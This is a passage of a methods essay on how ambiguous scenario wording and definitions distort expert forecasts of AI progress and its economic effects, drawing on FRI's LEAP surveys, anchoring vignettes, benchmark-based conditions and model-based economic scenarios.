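A survey can detect some misunderstandings by checking whether a respondent's scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to their unconditional forecast. For example, an economist might give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is 2.5%, which matches an unconditional forecast of 2.5%. Another economist might give the same probabilities and unconditional forecast, but enter 0%, 0.6% and 1.3% for the three scenarios. These can't all be forecasts of total growth, since even the rapid progress forecast is below 2.5%. The economist may have entered only the growth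 that AI adds on top of a normal year, a mistake that a comprehension check about robots would not catch.

Only the respondent can explain an inconsistency that a program flags. Karger and colleagues checked forecasts for coherence and recontacted respondents whose answers conflicted, giving them a chance to update. This is the closest the economic survey came to a flexible interview. It probably removed many slips, and it was fairer to respondents than deleting their answers.

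Respondents who are recontacted about conflicting numbers can resolve the conflict by changing whichever number is easiest, without reconsidering what the scenario means. Their corrected answers then look more reliable than they are. Before inviting a revision, researchers could ask, "Which of these numbers did you not intend, and what had you taken the question to mean?" This would preserve a record of how respondents first understood the question.

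Coherence checks also miss misreadings that respondents apply consistently. An economist who imagines clumsy robots in place of the scenario's robots will still pass if every answer makes the same substitution. So will an economist who consistently takes "rapid" to include anything better than today's chatbots. Passing the check shows that a respondent reasoned consistently about some set of scenarios, which may not be the set FRI wrote.

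### Long discussions between people who disagree

Respondents can find each other's misunderstandings if they talk for long enough. FRI tried this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad (Rosenberg, Karger et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were AI experts, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mainly superforecasters.

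Over several weeks, the participants read background material, discussed the arguments and looked for cruxes, which here meant events before 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. At the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap.

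If the two groups had merely been using words differently, this much conversation should have revealed it. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the possibility that participants hadn't understood each other, partly because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on a forecast that depends on a definition, both giving a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.

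The discussions showed how much the choice of outcome and period mattered. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The two groups were close on this question, although their answers to the first had differed by a factor of 170. A survey with only the first question would have suggested that the sceptics thought AI was almost harmless.

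Two people who can each summarise why the other worries about powerful AI may still be imagining different AIs, because many different systems could meet a threshold of 95% of domains. Discussion also means that participants' final forecasts are no longer independent opinions, because they learn from each other and may adopt each other's vocabulary.

This method takes too much time to use with a whole panel. If each of LEAP's 339 experts spent even 25 hours in discussion, the total would be about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The method would be better used with a few pairs of respondents who have very different forecasts, while a survey is still in draft. The survey's designers could then turn whatever confused those pairs into probes and checks for everyone else.

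### Anchoring vignettes

Respondents answer probes in sentences, which are difficult to compare. Anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed for surveys across countries, produce comparable answers. Respondents first rate themselves on a scale, then rate several fictional people on the same scale. Everyone reads about the same fictional people, so two respondents who rate them differently must be using the scale differently.

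In the best-known application, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China had none. Both groups also rated fictional citizens with more or less influence over their government, and Chinese respondents gave these citizens high ratings too. King and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the fictional citizens. Mexico then ranked above China.

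The method can be adapted to AI by replacing the fictional people with fixed capability profiles. Respondents would classify three of them as slow, moderate or rapid progress:

- **The coder** completes almost all software jobs of up to two days. People still run the research laboratories, and household robots are slow and need help.
- **The thinker** writes better software than any freelancer and does years of research in weeks. Its robots are no better than the coder's.
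- **The all-rounder** matches the thinker at software and research. In addition, its robots do chores in any home at human speed, and its robo-taxis go wherever a human can drive.

Three imaginary respondents, Dana, Eli and Farah, hold exactly the same beliefs about AI. To keep the example simple, suppose they all think that one of these profiles will describe the end of 2030, and they give the coder a 50% chance, the thinker 30% and the all-rounder 20%. Their forecasts are very different because they classify the profiles differently.

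| | Coder (50%) | Thinker (30%) | All-rounder (20%) | Forecast: slow / moderate / rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| Eli | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid | 0% / 50% / 50% |
| Farah | Slow | Moderate | Moderate | 50% / 50% / 0% |

A researcher who had only the last column would report that experts put the chance of rapid progress anywhere between zero and 50%. The classifications show that Dana, Eli and Farah all give a 50% chance of AI at least as capable as the thinker. Dana and Farah call the thinker moderate, so their probability of such AI is the sum of their "moderate" and "rapid" answers. Eli calls the thinker rapid, so Eli's probability is the "rapid" answer alone.

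The correction can't show how Eli and Farah divide the 50% between the thinker and the all-rounder, because each put both profiles in the same category. Only Dana's forecast for the all-rounder, 20%, is visible. Real futures will also fall between the profiles, and Dana's line between slow and moderate could lie anywhere from just above the coder to just below the thinker, so the corrected figure is approximate. Adding more profiles would narrow that range but make the survey longer.

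Anchoring vignettes depend on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that respondents apply the same standard to the vignettes as to their main answer. An AI survey could easily violate this assumption, because a respondent may compare a short profile with FRI's text line by line but forecast 2030 from a general impression of how fast AI is progressing. The assumption would also fail if FRI combined the profiles with its original panel-share question, because respondents would classify the profiles by their own standard but forecast how other people would vote.

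The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that respondents understand each vignette in the same way on average. The method seems partly circular here, because a capability profile is also a written description of AI. Someone who treats the listed abilities as samples of a much larger set will imagine a more powerful thinker than someone who takes the list literally. But a profile can be narrower than a scenario, can state what the AI is unable to do, and need not describe a future that anyone expects. Each profile above also describes an AI at least as capable as the one before it, so anyone who rates the all-rounder below the thinker has either misread a profile or stopped paying attention.

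Some of the differences between respondents' classifications will be noise, because people find borderline cases hard. Marti and colleagues dealt with this by asking every question twice. If FRI repeated one profile in a later wave and a fifth of the panel changed their classification, much of the apparent difference between respondents would be due to individuals answering inconsistently.

The order of the questions also matters. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) found in randomised experiments that putting the vignettes before the self-assessment encourages respondents to use the scale in a common way. In an AI survey, profiles placed after the forecast reveal how respondents read the scenarios without help. Placing them before the forecast may bring those readings closer together, particularly if the survey also states how FRI would classify each profile. Randomly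 giving half the panel each order would show how much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in classification.

### Five questions about one scenario

A survey can't test every reading of every scenario. The set below covers the rapid scenario, for respondents who have just forecast economic growth under it. The times are estimates for someone who has already read the scenario.

| Follow-up question | What it tests | Time |
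|---|---|---|
| "In the world you pictured, what could AI and robots do, and what could they still not do?" (One or two sentences, with "I didn't picture this" as an option) | The capability profile behind the forecast | 90 seconds |
| "If AI had these abilities but the law kept it out of most workplaces, would that still be rapid progress?" | Whether the respondent separates capability from adoption | 20 seconds |
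| "Would you call each of these three profiles slow, moderate or rapid?" | Where the respondent draws the lines | 90 seconds |
| "After 2030, did you assume that AI stopped improving, improved more slowly, kept its pace or sped up?" (Or "I made no assumption") | What the respondent added to the scenario | 20 seconds |
| "Here is what we meant on each of these points. What is your growth forecast now?" | Whether the misreadings mattered | 50 seconds |

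The open question comes first because the later ones mention robots, law and the years after 2030, which would suggest answers to respondents. The last question needs a comparison group that is asked for a new forecast without seeing the explanation. The 11% of answers that changed between two standardised interviews suggest that people sometimes change a forecast just because they are asked for it again.

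The whole set takes about four and a half minutes. That would add 10% to the 44 minutes the median expert spent on a LEAP survey, which is serious when FRI already worries about tired respondents. It would add less than 1% to the economic survey, which took eight hours.

FRI could ask only a random quarter of LEAP's 339 experts, or about 85 people. With 85 answers, an estimate that 40% of experts pictured weaker robots would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is too imprecise to correct anybody's growth forecast, but precise enough to distinguish a misreading that affects one expert in twenty from one that affects nearly half the panel. Answering would take the experts about six and a half hours in total, which is less than a single respondent spent on the economic survey and averages a little over a minute per person across the whole panel.

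## What can more precise definitions fix, and what can they not?

Decision analysts check the wording of a forecast with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard, a founder of their field, popularised. A definition passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could tell whether the event happened without having to interpret the wording. "US GDP grew by more than 4% in 2030, according to the first official estimate" passes, but "AI transformed the US economy in 2030" fails because the clairvoyant would have to decide how much change counts as a transformation.

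In the *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions a year later, and one with several conditions has to meet all of them to count as correct. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction doesn't define AGI, so it has no conditions to grade.

### Rewriting one sentence

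FRI's rapid scenario is far more detailed, but the clairvoyant still couldn't judge whether many of its sentences had come true. For example, it says "Autonomous researchers can collapse years-long research timelines into days, weeks, or months". The clairvoyant would ask which research this covers, how much of it, and whether the results have to be any good. The word "can" causes another problem, because even a clairvoyant who sees everything that happens doesn't see what an AI system could have done if asked.

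A version that passes might read:

> Before the end of 2030, a public test randomly selects 100 projects from those the US National Science Foundation funded in 2025 for at least three years. AI systems complete 50 or more of them without human direction, each in under 90 days, and most reviewers rate the results at least as highly as the human team's.

Under the revised definition, readers who disagreed about which research the original definition covers have to forecast the same thing. A project that needs three summers of fieldwork can't finish in 90 days, and the random draw includes such projects in proportion to how common they are.

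The rewrite also excludes the part of medicine that matters most for a forecast of life expectancy, because the National Science Foundation doesn't normally fund clinical trials. And if nobody pays for the test, the condition is false however good AI becomes, even though FRI wanted its scenarios to include abilities that nobody uses. Changing "complete" to "would complete" fixes this second problem, but then the clairvoyant has to know the result of a test that never took place.

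The new version is also about five times as long as the original. If FRI rewrote every sentence this way, each scenario would take up several pages, and tired respondents would skim them.

### LEAP's definition of AGI

FRI wrote a definition with numerical thresholds for LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

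- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This settles several questions that the scenarios leave open. Robots are irrelevant, and so is a system that a company keeps for its own use. The cost rule here compares the price of the work, so it doesn't penalise a system for being fast, whereas one reading of the scenarios' rule could.

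The clairvoyant would still need to ask whether FRI's 90% refers to the number of tasks or to the hours spent on them. Suppose a tax accountant's job consists of 21 tasks, and AI is better than a top accountant at 16 of them. That is 76% of the tasks, which is too few. But if the other five take up only 3% of the accountant's hours, the 16 tasks account for 97% of the hours, which is enough. The word "every" is clear but extremely demanding, since AI falling short in a single profession would delay AGI.

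FRI also gives a different definition in a footnote to the same announcement, where AGI arrives in the first year when an AI product on the market beats the best human results on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that beats 95% of professionals at everything, but never the very best, meets only the definition in the main text. One that beats the best people at 95% of all tasks but can't do a judge's job meets only the definition in the footnote. FRI doesn't explain the difference. Respondents probably saw the longer definition, because FRI presents the forecasts as answers "according to this definition", but the announcement alone doesn't prove it.

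FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the question will be settled by a vote, not by testing AI in every occupation. It easily passes the clarity test, since the clairvoyant only has to count votes. But it would pass even if panelists ignored the thresholds and voted on their general impression. The thresholds make the forecast more precise only to the extent that future panelists read them and apply them in the same way, and that today's respondents expect those panelists to do so.

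The vote can also come later than the date AI meets the criteria. If AI met them all in 2038 but half the panel wasn't convinced until three years later, the answer would be 2041.

### Comparing answers to different questions

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives an overall probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

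In the same wave, FRI asked when the rapid scenario will arrive. That forecast would be the best comparison for the AGI forecast, but FRI didn't include it in the announcement. The closest published figure is from the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that "rapid" best matched AI progress by the end of 2030.

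The two questions differ in almost every respect, which may explain why these numbers look odd together. Experts seem to have thought the rapid scenario, with robots that can work in any home in the world, slightly more likely by 2030 than AGI without any robots by 2039.

| | Rapid progress, first wave | AGI, eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Excluded |
| Standard | Closest of three descriptions | At least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation |
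| Cost limit | A human professional's salary | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Availability | AI only has to be capable | AI has to be on sale |
| Question | Share of panelists who will choose it | Probability that most panelists will agree |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The 23% is a forecast share of votes, not a probability. Even if it were a probability, both forecasts could be right, because AI that is a little closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one counts as rapid, and it may still be far from outperforming top professionals in every occupation.

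Nine more years should close much of that distance, though. Suppose 80% of the futures that count as rapid in 2030 lead to a vote for AGI by 2039, and so do 10% of the others. If rapid progress has a 23% chance, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 26% (0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.1). For that chance to be 20%, respondents would have to be more pessimistic about what happens after 2030. If rapid progress instead has the 14% chance that economists gave it in the economic survey, the same calculation gives 20%, and the conflict disappears. Experts became more optimistic about AI's impact between the two waves, so the passage of time doesn't explain the conflict.

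Another pair of forecasts allows a better comparison, because both come from the eighth wave. FRI asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Respondents gave their own probabilities for AI's impact rather than predicting a vote about it.

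Much of this gap could come from comparing a mean with a median. If five experts gave an event chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, the median would be 20% and the mean 33%. Some experts may also reasonably think that AI can matter as much as agriculture without beating top professionals in every office job.

If some of the gap remains after allowing for all this, the likeliest reason is that respondents apply numerical thresholds strictly but judge a described world by its overall impression. AI that does badly in one profession isn't AGI under FRI's definition, but people may still feel it belongs in the rapid scenario. The published figures aren't comparable enough to prove this. FRI could test it on the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves. It could check how many gave rapid progress by 2030 a higher number than AGI by 2039, then ask those people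 why.

### Separate scenarios for each domain

Uneven progress is the main reason careful readers choose different scenarios. Some respondents already deal with it by inventing their own categories. One economist quoted by Karger and colleagues based an unconditional forecast for 2030 on a "Slow+" scenario, in which some abilities come closer to the moderate level.

FRI could instead describe each domain separately and ask what growth to expect if, for example, cognitive AI reaches the rapid level while robotics stays at the slow level. Respondents would no longer have to decide which domain matters most when they choose a best match. Subtracting this forecast from their forecast for rapid progress in both domains would show how much growth they expect from robots.

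FRI's scenarios cover five domains (research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics) at three levels each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The economic survey asked for three conditional forecasts of each outcome at each of two dates, or six per outcome, whereas covering every combination would take 486. A practical version would merge the four cognitive domains into one and use only the moderate and rapid levels. That would leave four combinations and eight forecasts per outcome, but it would not cover slow progress.

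Some combinations are also hard to imagine. If AI can do years of research in weeks, it should be able to design better robots. A respondent who has to assume that robots are still clumsy may look for a reason, such as a shortage of materials or a strict safety law, and that reason could itself lower the growth forecast. Respondents who agree on what robots can do could then give different forecasts because they assumed different reasons.

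### Conditions tied to test scores

It is much easier to tell whether AI has reached a test score than whether it matches a paragraph about research. In the pilot by METR and FRI, one condition was a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code for each task, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. A score of 1.4 is roughly the average of the best human results.

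This precise condition hardly changed the forecasts, whereas the much vaguer condition that specialists agree AI can replace researchers changed the experts' forecasts a lot. One participant expected some "training to the test", even if unintentional, which would let AI get the result without the broader skill.

Events since then support that doubt. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's test results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the best result was 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, which is above the human baseline for those tasks. But Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean AI can automate AI research, because the tasks give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code. The same forecasters did worse on questions closer to what people care about. They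 expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

People can misread a score as well. The maximum scores on the seven RE-Bench tasks average 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that. Epoch AI suspects from their rationales that they never considered the maximum, although the survey gave them enough information to calculate it.

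A benchmark score can also become useless as a forecast condition within weeks. In LEAP's fourth wave, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. If FRI had used "AI reaches 33% by 2030" as the condition for an economic forecast, respondents would have imagined a distant future when the condition was about to be met.

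The 33% score also comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a note under FRI's post. One more correct solution would have raised the score by almost seven percentage points. The problems also change over time, so the same score on a later set may require more or less ability.

An organization that runs a test or rating can also discontinue it. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, and the question ended without an answer.

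### Scenarios built from numbers

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe possible futures with the inputs to an economic model instead of a story. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Each scenario specifies how five quantities develop until 2030:

- the share of tasks that AI affects
- how widely people use AI for those tasks
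- how much productivity rises in each task
- how much of AI's use replaces workers instead of helping them
- how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates

Two more numbers describe how hard it is for workers to change occupations and how slowly wages adjust. Anyone who enters the same inputs gets the same economy.

Defining scenarios with numbers removes a lot of vagueness. If AI affects half of all tasks and people use it in 20% of those cases, it plays a part in 10% of the work. If they use it in 60% of those cases, it plays a part in 30%. A written scenario might describe both as "wide use".

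US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario, and 32% higher in the extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. By contrast, the median economist in FRI's survey expected average growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s if progress is rapid. This gap doesn't show that Korinek and colleagues disagree with the economists, because the figures cover different periods and the extreme scenario assumes that AI already does almost half of today's cognitive work, while FRI left respondents to forecast how much people would use AI. Researchers can't learn how much adoption experts expect from a scenario that already fixes it.

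The model's structure also builds in assumptions that respondents might dispute. It leaves out financial crises, catastrophes, rapid advances in robotics, and some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. But someone who expects automated research to cause explosive growth can't express that belief by changing the model's inputs.

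Wording matters again when researchers ask people for the model's inputs. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about when AI will be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people will use it, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model produced an economy close to the substantial scenario. The survey answers depend on what each person thinks it means for AI to be "able" to do a task. The model calculates the consequences consistently, but its results don't show whether respondents understood the questions in the same way.

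### Leaving the decision to a panel

A panel can judge cases that nobody foresaw when writing the definition. If AI in 2030 is excellent at biology but very poor at law, panelists can weigh the strength against the weakness, while a fixed threshold might give an absurd result.

A panel needs a clear voting rule, and FRI's rules have improved. In one part of the economic survey, FRI asked for the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts". Unlike the forecast share in LEAP's first wave, this is the probability of a definite event. But a scenario can win with only 35% of the vote if the other two get 33% and 32%. The AGI question avoids this by requiring a majority.

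No voting rule can make panelists read the definition the same way, but FRI could reduce the problem by having them vote on each domain separately before choosing an overall scenario. The five extra votes would take each panelist a few minutes in 2030 and wouldn't lengthen today's survey. If the panel then split between "moderate" and "rapid", the domain votes would show whether panelists disagreed about the robots or only about how much weight to give them. Forecasters would still have to guess how future panelists will weigh the domains.

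### What a longer text leaves open

Adding detail to a scenario makes it clearer but also less likely. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). With twenty details, it is about 1%. A forecast that assumes every detail therefore applies to only a small share of possible futures, and most respondents will think it irrelevant. FRI avoids this with its best-match rule, but that rule brings back the vagueness the details were supposed to remove.

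Many of the missing facts have nothing to do with AI. In LEAP's tenth wave, respondents forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that many doubted AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are poor. Even with a perfect description of AI in 2030, respondents wouldn't know how many clinics there will be in 2050. FRI could specify the number of clinics too, but then the scenario would contain much of the answer.

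Even a precise definition of a scenario for 2030 also doesn't specify what happens in later decades. In the rationales that Karger and colleagues printed, one economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Another thought that AI would more or less stop improving at some point, and doubted that systems based on language models could ever reach the rapid level. Both had read the same text, and a clearer description of household robots in 2030 would not have reduced their disagreement.

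The AI capabilities that respondents compare a definition with also change, sometimes while a survey is open. LEAP's eighth wave asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model that reached 3.1 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. In April, that forecast meant expecting the record to more than double in eight months, but by May 9 it meant expecting almost no further progress.

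This makes changes of opinion over longer periods hard to interpret. Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026, so abilities that seemed remote to respondents in 2025 may have seemed ordinary a year later. FRI repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 nine months after first asking it, and the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The experts may expect more from AI, or they may have a different idea of what such a technology looks like now that they have used better AI, or both.

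FRI's definition of AGI fixes the human standard at 2025, so a panelist who votes in 2045 will have to know how well a top accountant or translator worked twenty years earlier. Few people will remember. Researchers could preserve the standard by collecting samples of professionals' work from 2025, along with the instructions they received and the hours they took. Future panelists could then compare AI's work with the samples, but only in the occupations the collection covers.
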